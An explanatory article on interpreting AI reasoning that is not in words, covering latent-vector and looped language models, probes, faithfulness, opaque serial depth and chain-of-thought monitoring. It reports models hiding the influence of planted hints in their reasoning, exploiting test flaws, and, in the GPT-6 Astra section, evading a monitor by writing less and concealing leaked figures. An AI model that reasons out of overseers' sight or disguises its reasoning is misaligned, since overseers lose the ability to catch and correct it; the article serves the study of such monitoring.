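# Interpretability of AI reasoning that is not in words

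## What is reasoning without words, and why is it hard to check?

Interpretability is the study of how AI systems arrive at their outputs. One branch deals with systems whose intermediate steps are lists of numbers, simulated outcomes or program instructions rather than sentences a person can read. "Reasoning" here means the computation a system does to reach an answer, whether or not the system has any understanding or awareness.

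### Words and vectors

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector using arithmetic that draws on what the model has computed for earlier tokens. The vector that each layer passes on is called a hidden state. After the last layer, the model uses the hidden state to score every token in the vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again at the first layer.

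A chain of thought is text that a model writes before its answer. Asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm, a model may first write that the third side is 13 cm and then add the three lengths to get 30 cm. The model has to write each intermediate result using its vocabulary. According to *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of latent reasoning in chess, a hidden state may represent several plausible next steps, and the model discards the alternatives when it settles on one word. This slightly overstates the loss, because standard models also keep a cache of earlier internal computations, which Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2025) count as a hidden state in *A Survey on Latent Reasoning*. But only the chosen word is fed back into the model's first layer.

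Some systems use latent reasoning with continuous vectors, in which the model carries its intermediate results forward as numbers instead of words. Coconut, for example, feeds the last hidden state back into the model where the next word would go. Looped models run the same layers several times before they produce a word. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) says that such vectors, sometimes called "neuralese", have "no inherent textual interpretation".

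An agent with a learned world model predicts how its situation would change after each possible action and chooses by comparing the predictions. For example, a delivery robot computes where it would end up after turning left or right and takes the turn that ends nearer the door. A training or search procedure can also find a compact program, which is a short set of instructions, such as a warehouse controller that sends a vehicle to the charger whenever its battery is below 20 per cent and the charger is free. A person can read such a program line by line but may still find its behaviour over a thousand steps hard to follow.

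Vectors are appealing partly because they can hold more information than words. Picking one word from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most log₂(100,000) bits, or about 17. A vector of 2,048 numbers at 16 bits each can store 32,768 bits, nearly 2,000 times as much. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives general formulas for both capacities. A run of n tokens from a vocabulary of size V has a capacity of n·log₂V bits, and m vectors have a capacity of m·d·log₂B, where d is the number of usable coordinates and B is the number of values a reader can tell apart in each. A vector's capacity can therefore be much smaller than the number of bits it stores. If only 100 coordinates were usable, with 16 distinguishable values each, one vector would have a capacity of 400 bits.

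Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, froze a language model and adjusted a single input vector until the model could reproduce a given text from it. For Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model with vectors of 2,048 numbers, the theoretical limit is about 1,931 tokens, but the longest book passages it restored almost perfectly were 512 tokens long, and the longest strings of random words were 316. Even these figures overstate what a vector would hold during reasoning, because the researchers tuned each vector to store one particular text. A hidden state produced while a model works on a problem has no such tuning, and it may hold noise and spurious correlations along with useful computation (*What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, 2026). The 32,768 bits are therefore an upper limit on storage and do not measure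 how much a model uses. This makes the reasoning hard to check, because a one-word label for a hidden state might cover nearly everything in it or almost nothing, and the capacity figure doesn't show which.

### Tracing a decision and justifying it

People who ask for an account of a decision may want it traced or justified. Tracing a decision means finding its internal causes, while justifying it means giving reasons for it that a person can assess. An account can do one well and fail at the other.

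Suppose a bank screens loan applications with a neural network, and the network turns down Ana, who earns €2,000 a month and pays €900 a month on existing debts. An engineer finds that one coordinate of a hidden state in the ninth layer was unusually high. Lowering it turns Ana's refusal into an approval, and raising it turns other people's approvals into refusals. The engineer has done a good job of tracing the decision, but Ana still cannot judge whether the refusal was right, because she cannot tell whether the coordinate stands for her debts, her postcode or something nobody has a name for.

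Now suppose the bank writes to Ana that her repayments take 45 per cent of her income, while its lending rules allow at most 40. The figures are correct and the rule is public, so she can check the reasons and contest them. But when the engineer reruns her application with repayments of €300, the network still rejects it, and when he changes the postcode, the network approves it. The bank has given Ana a sound justification for the refusal without telling her what caused it.

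*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which draws on the social sciences, distinguishes explaining a decision from justifying it. A justification gives reasons why the decision is good and need not describe how it was actually made. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, make the same distinction and add that neither of the main European laws in the area, the General Data Protection Regulation and the AI Act, defines "explanation". In credit scoring, according to Górski (2026) in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, applicants tend to learn either too little (that an AI system was involved) or too much (formulas and weights with no link to their own situation). An applicant who is told that her age of 55 contributed 40 per cent towards a rejection learns something about the model but not why being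 55 should count against her. Górski wants the legal right to an explanation to include a legal justification as well as a technical account.

*All you need is…. justification* (Muralidharan and Savulescu, 2026) goes further and argues that an algorithm that can show why its decisions are correct is better for fairness, trust and the chance to contest a decision than a transparent one. Ana's second case is a reason to hesitate, because refusing her was justifiable but the refusal was still caused by her postcode. A defender of their view could answer that the fault would show when the bank refused a debt-free applicant from the same street, since it would have no sound justification for doing so. That is true, but the bank would then find the problem only after wronging an applicant, whereas a trace could have shown it beforehand.

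An account is faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the decision, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, took both definitions from earlier work and urged researchers to stop conflating them. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) calls a language model's explanation plausible if it coheres with human reasoning. Plausibility is a weaker requirement than justification, because people can find false reasons convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an account that the judge takes to be the model's real process. A plausible but unfaithful account may be the worst case there, because the judge would be relying on an inaccurate description of how the model made its prediction.

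Readers cannot detect an unfaithful explanation by examining it more closely. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text as its "explanation", choosing random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with its help, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model works. Tests of faithfulness therefore cannot rely on human ratings of the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect every explanation to simplify and so to fail somewhere, so they prefer to ask how faithful it is and on which inputs. When designers call a system interpretable by construction, they treat that as a claim that needs proof.

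### What written reasoning leaves out

The written chain of thought is an imperfect standard for judging wordless reasoning, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. They set four conditions for a faithful chain. Each step must matter to the answer, the answer must depend on the steps, the chain must include every important cause, and the reasoning should be valid. They apply the last condition less strictly because a model may really have reasoned badly. Written reasoning often fails the third condition by leaving out important causes.

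The classic demonstration is by Turpin and colleagues (2023), as reported by Barez and colleagues. They reordered the options in a prompt's multiple-choice examples so that the correct answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, both long superseded, often chose that letter on a new question even when it was wrong. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent, and the models' written explanations gave reasons for the wrong answers without ever mentioning the pattern. Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length. They planted a hint in the question and measured how often a model that used the hint mentioned it in its reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent.

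Those percentages do not carry over to written reasoning in general. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) with the same six kinds of hint and found rates of mention from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. The rates also depend on the method of counting, and three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave results that spread over 12.9 percentage points. Barez and colleagues themselves cite a warning that hint tests can overstate the problem. In a keyword count by Young, about 87.5 per cent of reasoning texts contained some acknowledgement of the hint, compared with 28.6 per cent of answers, which suggests that the reasoning text is at least much better than the answer alone.

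A model can also leave out how it reached an answer when no one has planted a hint. Researchers who examined Claude 3.5 Haiku's internals as it added 36 and 59 found that it combined a calculation with something like a lookup table for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60". When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding digits and carrying the one.

The text can still be useful despite these problems. The best-known case for reading it is *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by some forty researchers from AI companies, institutes and universities. Its argument does not depend on the chain being complete. It focuses on monitorability, which is whether an overseer can catch misbehaviour by reading the chain. This differs from faithfulness, because a chain can omit a good deal and still reveal a plan. For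 example, models that exploited flaws in their tests have written phrases such as "Let's hack" in their reasoning.

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect this to work. The first is that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. The second is that some reasoning has to be written out because of the architecture. In a Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, information moves up through the layers, and a layer can also draw on earlier tokens. Information from an upper layer can return to a lower one only as a written token. A long enough series of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text, which acts as the model's working memory. Korbak and colleagues add that people can understand this text by default, because the model learned to use language from human writing.

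The authors call this opportunity fragile. Training that rewards only correct final answers may let the text drift away from readable English. Rewarding the chain for looking good may make it a worse record of how the model reached its answer. A model that reasons in continuous vectors may not need to write its steps down at all, because it has a direct route from its upper layers back to its lower ones. The authors also warn that when a model can do a task without writing, a harmless-looking chain is weak evidence that the model is safe.

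### Probes and interventions

With no text to read, researchers have to examine the hidden states themselves. The simplest instrument is a linear probe, a small classifier that estimates from a hidden state whether some property holds. To build one for the loan model, a researcher would collect hidden states from many applications, label each by whether repayments exceed 40 per cent of income, and fit a list of weights w and a constant b so that the formula

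p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

gives values near 1 for the applications over the limit and near 0 for the rest. Here h is the hidden state, w·h means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, and sigmoid(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) squeezes any score s into the range between 0 and 1. Take a hidden state of just two numbers, h = (2, −1), with w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1. The score is 1.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) − 1 = 1.5, and sigmoid(1.5) is about 0.82, so the probe puts the chance that this applicant is over the limit at 82 per cent.

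A successful probe shows that the hidden state contains the information, but not that the model uses it. Researchers can test whether the model uses it with an intervention. They change the hidden state, for instance by shifting h until the probe's estimate drops to 0.1, and check whether the loan decision changes too.

Both methods have produced results in language models. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) cites findings that hidden states carry information about whether an answer will be correct before the model writes out the relevant reasoning, and that adjusting a handful of internal features can raise accuracy without any prompt to reason in words. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) also cites work that recovered intermediate variables from hidden states and work that steered behaviour by altering them. But a probe detects only what someone trained it to detect.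 Ana's bank could build an excellent probe for debt and still miss the cause of her refusal because it had never labelled the postcodes.

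## How do language models reason in continuous vectors?

Coconut and similar models use hidden states in place of words, while looped models repeat layers before producing each word. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) call the first approach width-based, because extra positions lengthen the sequence, and the second depth-based, because extra passes through the layers deepen the computation.

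### Feeding the hidden state back

An ordinary model picks a token, then looks up the token's embedding, the vector that represents it at the first layer. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought") that skips both steps in latent mode. A marker after the question switches the model into this mode, where the last hidden state at each position becomes the input at the next. A second marker switches the model back to words for the answer.

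To find the third side of the right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm, a model that reasons in words writes 13 and then reads it as input. Coconut feeds its hidden state back in without converting it to a word, so the state may hold the 13, the 13 with some information about the upcoming sum, or a pattern that matches no word. Later positions can use this latent token as they would a written one. Each latent token still requires a full pass through the layers, so Coconut saves time only if it needs fewer of them than a written solution needs words. Hao and colleagues tried ending the latent phase with a small classifier and with a fixed number of latent tokens. The two methods worked about equally well, and they kept the fixed number.

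Training is harder, because no dataset contains the right vectors. Hao and colleagues started with written solutions and replaced the steps with latent tokens in stages. For a three-step solution, the model first trains on the whole text. In the next stage, two latent tokens replace step one, and the model writes steps two and three and the answer. Then four latent tokens replace steps one and two. In the last stage, six latent tokens replace all three steps, and the model writes only the answer. In general, stage k replaces the first k steps with k × c latent tokens, where c was 2 for school mathematics and 1 for logic puzzles.

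Only the remaining text counts towards the training loss, the measure of error that training reduces. A latent token has no target of its own and is trained only to help the model predict the text that follows, so it doesn't have to hold the content of the step it replaced.

Coconut needed the stages to learn useful latent reasoning. Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter OpenAI model from 2019, on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. With the stages, Coconut solved 34.1 per cent of the problems. When they trained it in its final form from the start, using only questions and answers, it solved 14.4 per cent, slightly less than a model that answered immediately (16.5 per cent). The method is also slow to train, because n latent tokens require n + 1 passes through the model, which must run one after another.

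Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, suspected that the stages were also what held Coconut back, because whatever the model fails to learn in one stage carries over into the next. They replaced the stages with self-distillation. Distillation means training one model, the student, to match another, the teacher, and in CODI the same network plays both parts. As the teacher, it learns to write out a solution step by step. As the student, it sees only the question, produces six latent tokens and then answers. Both reach the phrase "The answer is:", and training pulls the student's hidden state at the colon towards the teacher's. The total loss is

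L = α·L(teacher) + β·L(student) + γ·L(match)

The first two terms measure errors in the text that each role has to produce, and α, β and γ are fixed weights. The third compares the hidden states at the colon, layer by layer, over all M layers:

L(match) = (1/M) · Σ |h(teacher) − h(student)|

If the teacher's hidden state at some layer is (2, −1) and the student's is (1.5, 0), that layer adds 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 to the sum, before a scaling step that evens out the layers' contributions. This term adjusts only the student's side, so it doesn't shift the teacher's hidden states towards those of a student that hasn't learned anything yet.

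Shen and colleagues chose the colon because, according to their derivation, a written solution roughly adds a shift to the hidden state there, and the student can learn to reproduce that shift without the text. The derivation leaves out the softmax step in the attention mechanism, so it motivates the choice but doesn't prove it right. The experiments are stronger evidence. GPT-2 solved 43.7 per cent of GSM8K with the full method and 24.5 per cent without the matching term, even though the same network still learned to write good solutions. Accuracy also fell, to 31.7 per cent, when the teacher's text included the last step of the solution, probably because the teacher could copy the answer from that step, leaving less of the earlier reasoning in its hidden state for the student to learn from.

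Both methods train models on solutions written in ordinary steps, which may keep the vectors close to steps a person would recognise, although neither method specifies what a particular latent token should contain. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that models that acquire latent reasoning during pre-training, without such solutions to imitate, may be harder to interpret.

A model can feed its hidden state back and still reason in words. The Full-bandwidth transformer of August 2026, which the machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka describes in a September 2026 explainer, picks a word as usual and then combines that word's embedding with the previous hidden state. The model's reasoning text stays visible, but it is no longer all that the model passes to its next step.

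### Repeating layers within one word

Looped models add their computation before each word. The idea goes back at least to the Universal Transformer of 2018. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built the best-known recent example, Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters in three parts. Two opening layers turn the text into an encoded prompt e. A core of four layers then runs over and over, and two closing layers convert the result into probabilities for the next token. Each pass through the core computes

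s(t+1) = f(s(t), e)

where s(t) is the state after t passes, f is the core and s(0) is random noise. With 32 passes, the eight stored layers do the work of 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132. The model then emits one token and starts again for the next, so it can still write a chain of thought, with extra computation behind every word of it.

Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, call this a re-read loop, because the encoded prompt comes in again at every pass. In a carry loop the update is

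h(t+1) = f(h(t))

and the embedded prompt is the starting state h(0). The prompt enters once, and later passes have only what the state has kept of it. ByteDance's Ouro works this way. Its smaller version, with 1.4 billion parameters, has 24 layers, and its larger one, with 2.6 billion, has 48. Each runs its whole stack four times, so the larger one performs 192 layers' worth of computation per token.

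An example with single numbers shows why it matters whether a looped model receives the prompt again at every pass. Suppose each pass halves the state and adds the prompt, so that s(t+1) = 0.5·s(t) + e, with e = 4. Starting from 0, the state goes to 4, 6, 7, 7.5 and approaches 8. Starting from 20, it goes to 14, 11, 9.5, 8.75 and also approaches 8, so the end point depends on the prompt and not on the starting state. If the prompt were used only as the starting state, the state would halve at every pass and shrink towards zero whatever the prompt was. If each pass added 4 without halving the state, the state would grow without limit.

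Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, apply the same reasoning to real models. Following the work on Parcae, another family of re-read loops, they write the update as

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·e + R(x(t), e)

where A and B are matrices and R collects everything non-linear. The spectral radius of A, which is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, takes the place of the 0.5. If R is left aside, the state settles only when the spectral radius is below 1. In three ordinary models that other researchers had converted into re-read loops, Blayney and colleagues measured values from 0.45 to 0.52. *Parcae* (2026) builds stability in by limiting the matrices that mix the prompt into the state, which keeps the state from exploding.

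This analysis doesn't cover Huginn or Ouro, because both rescale the state as it passes through the layers. When Blayney and colleagues ran four models for 128 passes, the state soon settled in Huginn, Parcae and a converted Llama, but kept drifting in the smaller Ouro. Ouro was trained for only four passes, so 128 is far outside its normal use. Still, there is no reason to expect its state to approach a final value that researchers could examine.

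Geiping and colleagues trained Huginn with a random number of passes for each training sequence, 32 on average and occasionally many more, so that it would learn to give a usable result at any depth. To save memory, they adjusted the core using only the last eight passes. Huginn learned to predict the next token on 800 billion tokens of text, much of it code and mathematics, and needed no worked examples of latent reasoning. Parcae is also trained at random depths, averaging eight passes.

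*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) reports that Ouro was trained on 7.7 trillion tokens and always ran four passes. Ouro also learned an exit gate, which estimates after each pass whether to stop. A term in the training objective rewards the gate for spreading its estimates over several depths instead of concentrating them on one. The gate may not save any computation, since Raschka found that the released code computes every pass before it selects an output.

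Huginn has no trained gate, but it can stop when another pass would barely change its prediction. With a stopping rule of this kind, it took about 3.5 more passes on questions about moral scenarios than on high-school mathematics, according to Quanta Magazine's *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language* (2025). Olszowiec and colleagues found little evidence that the number of passes measures difficulty within a single kind of task. The eight looped models they tested each behaved much the same from the easiest to the hardest level of a set of competition problems. The one exception they report is that Huginn's preferred token changed more often on arithmetic as the numbers grew longer.

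The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (Wang et al., 2025) and the Tiny Recursive Model (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) also rely on looping, but they are small puzzle solvers, not language models. Each takes in a puzzle such as an unfinished Sudoku, revises an internal state many times and outputs a completed grid without writing out any steps.

### Several paths in one vector

Hao and colleagues claim that Coconut not only shortens written reasoning but also searches many paths at once, because a vector can hold several candidate steps. They tested this on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles they designed around invented categories. A puzzle might include the facts that Alex is a grimpus and that every grimpus is a rorpus, along with many irrelevant rules. The model must then decide which of two categories Alex belongs to. A model that follows one rule after another can reach a dead end, and a breadth-first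 search avoids getting stuck this way by exploring every branch one level at a time.

To see what Coconut was doing, Hao and colleagues switched it back to words early and recorded the probability it gave each category as the next step. In one puzzle, Alex belonged directly to four categories. After one latent token, the model gave the highest probability, 0.33, to "lempus". After two, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which lies on a different branch, below "grimpus". The researchers take this as a sign that the model had not ruled out the other branches. They suggest that postponing the choice helps because a category near the end of a branch is easier to judge than one near the beginning.

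Hanlin Zhu, Hao and others supplied a theory in *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025). As Dilgren and Wiegreffe summarise it, latent token i could be the average of the vectors for all the categories reachable in i steps:

v(i) = (1/|R(i)|) · Σ u(n), summed over every n in R(i)

Here R(i) is the set of reachable categories, |R(i)| is their number and u(n) is the vector for category n. Suppose lempus, grimpus, rorpus and bompus have the vectors (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). If one step from Alex reaches lempus and grimpus, then v(1) = (½, ½, 0, 0). If a second step adds rorpus, then v(2) = (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0). To decide whether Alex is a rorpus or a bompus, the model multiplies v(2) by each candidate's vector, entry by entry, and adds up the products. Rorpus gets ⅓ and bompus gets 0, so the answer is rorpus. A single step can therefore extend every branch at once without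 naming any of the categories. However, each category's share shrinks as the set grows, which would make it harder to pick out in a vector that also contains noise.

The theory's supporters trained a two-layer model from scratch on a modified ProsQA and found the predicted pattern, with higher products for reachable categories than for unreachable ones. This shows that a small network can learn such a search, but not that a pre-trained model learns one when researchers convert it to latent reasoning. Dilgren and Wiegreffe dispute that Coconut learns such a search, based on experiments that cut its latent tokens short.

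### Accuracy and cost

Dilgren and Wiegreffe retrained Coconut and CODI on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B and compared them with versions that wrote out their steps and versions that answered immediately. The tests included ProsQA and GSM8k-Aug, an enlarged version of GSM8K whose solutions consist only of equations. The token counts include latent tokens, markers and the answer.

| Method | GSM8k-Aug, Llama-3.2-1B: accuracy | Tokens | ProsQA, GPT-2: accuracy | Tokens |
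|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 30.1% | 4.2 | 76.0% | 9.5 |
| Written reasoning | 59.4% | 29.7 | 74.2% | 51.6 |
| Coconut | 35.7% | 10.2 | 98.0% | 15.5 |
| CODI | 56.0% | 13.2 | 81.6% | 18.2 |

On the mathematics problems, CODI comes within 3.4 percentage points of written reasoning while using fewer than half the tokens. Coconut scores only 5.6 points higher than answering immediately. Shen and colleagues had reported 45.3 per cent for Coconut on the same base model, about ten points more than Dilgren and Wiegreffe found. Dilgren and Wiegreffe attribute the difference to training settings and defend their lower figure by noting that Hao and colleagues got 31.7 per cent with a larger Llama. With results this dependent on training settings, it is hard to tell how good Coconut's design is.

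Coconut's lead on ProsQA seems to come mostly from its staged training and little from its latent vectors. In the original experiments, Hao and colleagues also ran the same staged training but deleted each reasoning step without putting latent tokens in its place. That version scored 95.5 per cent on ProsQA, against 97.0 for Coconut. On GSM8K, deleting the latent tokens lowered the score by 12.5 points, which suggests that they do contribute to the arithmetic. The lead on ProsQA also narrows with a better base model. With Llama-3.2-1B, written reasoning scores 95.2 per cent, Coconut 97.6 and CODI 99.0.

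CODI saves time, but the savings are small in absolute terms. On Llama-3.2-1B, Shen and colleagues measured 0.27 seconds per problem for CODI and 0.73 seconds for written equations. Solutions written in full sentences took 1.62 seconds, six times as long as CODI, but were about four points more accurate. These solutions averaged 69 tokens, so we can't infer from them how well six vectors would replace a chain of several thousand tokens.

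Looped models are usually compared with larger models that run each layer once. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* claims that the two Ouro models match models of up to 12 billion parameters, and attributes this to better use of stored knowledge rather than more of it. *Parcae* claims that its model matches others up to twice its size. Extra passes help some tasks more than others. Raschka reports that Huginn's score on a test of common-sense sentence completion levels off after about eight passes, while its scores in mathematics and programming keep improving. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) found that Huginn still did significantly better on GSM8K when it wrote out its steps than when it relied on extra passes alone.

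Parameter counts make looped models look more efficient than they are, because a layer that runs four times takes about four times the computation. Each extra pass also adds delay, and the cache of earlier computations usually grows with the number of passes, as *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) reports that after further training, Ouro-2.6B solved 26.7 per cent of the problems in AIME26, a hard mathematics competition, while the larger Qwen3-4B solved 3.3 per cent. But Ouro used more computation on every token and had a different kind of further training, so we can't attribute the whole gap to looping.

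*SMELT*, a September 2026 paper that Raschka summarises, provides a fairer test by comparing looped and ordinary models with about the same computation per token, number of parameters and cache size. It estimates that the looped models need 6.8 to 18 per cent less training computation to predict text equally well. This reduction is worthwhile, but much smaller than one would expect from the parameter counts.

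Openly released latent-reasoning models remain small. In October 2026, Olszowiec and colleagues put the released looped models at between 1 and 3.5 billion parameters. The largest in their study was still Huginn, from early 2025. Nanbeige4.2-3B, released in July 2026, is a little smaller and runs its 22 layers twice. Its developers found that a third pass improved it too little to justify the extra computation. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reproduced two latent-token methods, Coconut and CODI, on a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. The *SMELT* experiments went up to 54 billion parameters, and according to unconfirmed press reports, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also uses loops. Outside researchers can examine the internals of only the small models, so nearly everything they have learned about how latent reasoning works internally comes from those.

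## How much do frontier models now reason without writing it down?

Outside researchers can still estimate how much computation the designs of the largest commercial models allow between one written word and the next, and test what these models can do when they write little or nothing.

### Counting the steps between words

Serial depth is the number of computing steps that have to run one after another between two written words. A hypothetical model with 100 layers has a serial depth of 100 layers if each layer runs once. If the middle 60 layers run twice, the depth rises to 20 + 120 + 20 = 160, although the model has no more parameters. The millions of multiplications that a layer performs in parallel don't add to the depth, because none of them depends on another's result.

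Layers are a crude unit of serial computation, because engineers disagree about what counts as a layer and some kinds do more consecutive work than others. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) use a finer unit from complexity theory. They translate the network into a circuit in which each operation takes at most two numbers, then measure the longest path from input to output. Such a circuit can add four numbers in two steps, by adding two pairs at the same time and then adding the two sums. Adding n numbers takes log₂n steps, rounded up.

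Their smallest example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output, and it has a depth of 9. The first hidden layer takes 2 steps (a multiplication and an activation function), the second takes 4 (a multiplication, two rounds of addition and an activation function), and the output takes 3 (a multiplication and two rounds of addition).

Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computing steps with no readable intermediate result. In an ordinary Transformer, each written token counts as readable, so the chain starts again with every token. For Gemma 3, Google's family of open models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a depth of at most 4,490 steps for the 1-billion-parameter version and at most 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version. The upper bound is therefore only about 2.6 times as high for a model 27 times as large. The actual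 depths could be lower, because a shallower circuit might compute the same thing.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, set stricter rules for what counts as readable. The model must have learned its tokens by imitating material people can understand, such as text, code or images. Nothing except such tokens may pass through that point, and developers must not have turned the tokens into a code for some other kind of data. For a standard Transformer, the researchers, who did this work at the safety organisation Redwood Research, give the approximation

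depth ≈ L × (4·⌈log₂d⌉ + ⌈log₂S⌉ + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d the length of the hidden state, S the number of tokens in the context, and the brackets mean rounding up. With d = 4,096 and S = 131,072, each layer adds 4 × 12 + 17 + 17 = 82 steps. The invented model then has a depth of 8,200, or 13,120 if it repeats its middle layers. If it instead fed its hidden state back for 1,000 latent tokens, as Coconut does, the depth would be 8.2 million. For comparison, Sheffield and colleagues found no open model that reasons in words with a depth above 17,000.

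Running a block of layers twice is therefore a small change compared with reasoning in long runs of latent tokens, though not a negligible one. Open models have barely grown deeper in recent years, and Sheffield and colleagues estimate that doubling depth through loops is equivalent to years of ordinary scaling. A looped design also makes it easy to add more passes later.

Depth limits how much a model can compute before it writes, but a model doesn't have to use all of that capacity. Sheffield and colleagues designed their measure so that developers could determine it before training, so it doesn't reflect most of what training does. It stays the same if a model's reasoning text turns into gibberish, or if the model learns to do in a single pass what used to take three written steps. A model can therefore start writing down much less of its reasoning without becoming any deeper.

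### What OpenAI has confirmed about Astra's design

Two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, *The Information* reported that the model uses "recurrent depth", another name for looping. The report relied on an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development, according to *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026). Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the Redwood paper, said that if the news was true it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

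Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, answered that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. He did not deny that Astra uses loops. When Hashim's publication asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it back to that statement. OpenAI has thus confirmed a limit on depth, but the evidence for looping comes from the press report.

The two are compatible. If GPT-4 had 100 layers, like the invented model, a looped successor with a depth of 160 would be well within Pachocki's limit. As Hashim points out, such a model would still have to write down much of its reasoning on hard problems. But Astra may be a bigger jump from the models just before it than from GPT-4. Sheffield and colleagues think those models were about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, and that Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were. With GPT-4 still at 100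 layers and a predecessor at 67, for example, an Astra with a depth of 200 would be twice as deep as GPT-4 but about three times as deep as its predecessor.

Some critics think the exact factor hardly matters, because no company should give up any monitorability for performance. The first to do so, they argue, weakens the norm for everyone else. The argument has some force, since nothing about a depth of two GPT-4s makes it a natural place to stop. A blogger who finds Astra's low monitorability alarming takes a milder view of the leak. He writes in *An alien mind Jakub Pachocki warns us* that the leak briefly made things look even worse than they were, and that Pachocki hurried to correct it to prevent a race to the bottom. A competitor who wrongly believed that OpenAI had given up on readable reasoning would have less reason to protect its own.

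### Shorter reasoning, and more control over it

Whatever its architecture, Astra leaves overseers with less to read. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which a second model, the monitor, answered questions about what Astra had done during a task. In some tasks the researchers planted a hint and asked the monitor whether it had influenced Astra's answer. In others the monitor had to identify the steps Astra took, or predict whether its code cheated on a test. The monitor saw only the written reasoning, only the actions and final output, or everything. The score combines the share of real cases the monitor catches with the share of innocent cases it clears, so a monitor cannot do well by flagging everything.

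When the monitor could read only the reasoning, it did worse on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning. This was mostly because Astra wrote shorter reasoning, sometimes almost none, and left out the evidence the monitor needed. The gap mostly disappeared when Astra wrote at length, but it remained on two tests. One was a set of health questions in which the researchers had planted a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave seemingly independent grounds for them, much as in the older hint experiments.

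The monitor did better on Astra than on Sol when it saw only actions and output. This was partly a real improvement, because Astra's final answers more often acknowledged the planted information, but in one test Astra scored better because it concealed leaked figures more clumsily. When the monitor had access to everything, which is how OpenAI monitors Astra in use, it generally did worse on Astra than on Sol.

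OpenAI also prevented Astra from writing any reasoning and found that it could do far more than earlier models under the same restriction. This held even for tasks that require an immediate number, where a model can't write its working in the answer. Independent tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that Astra's time horizon without written reasoning (the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human) may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI has no plans to offer this mode to customers, but the ability still matters when written reasoning is available, because a model may leave out steps it doesn't need to write down.

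A separate measure, controllability, is how well a model can shape its reasoning text on request. Researchers give the model a problem and an instruction about its reasoning, such as to avoid a certain word or use only lower-case letters, and count how often it complies. A low score is reassuring because a model that cannot follow such instructions would probably struggle to disguise its reasoning from a monitor.

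In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented models' low scores for controlling their written reasoning as reassuring. Most of the models in the accompanying study scored below 10 per cent, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. When GPT-5.2 was told not to use the word "XOR", it used the word, flagged the mistake and then used it four more times.

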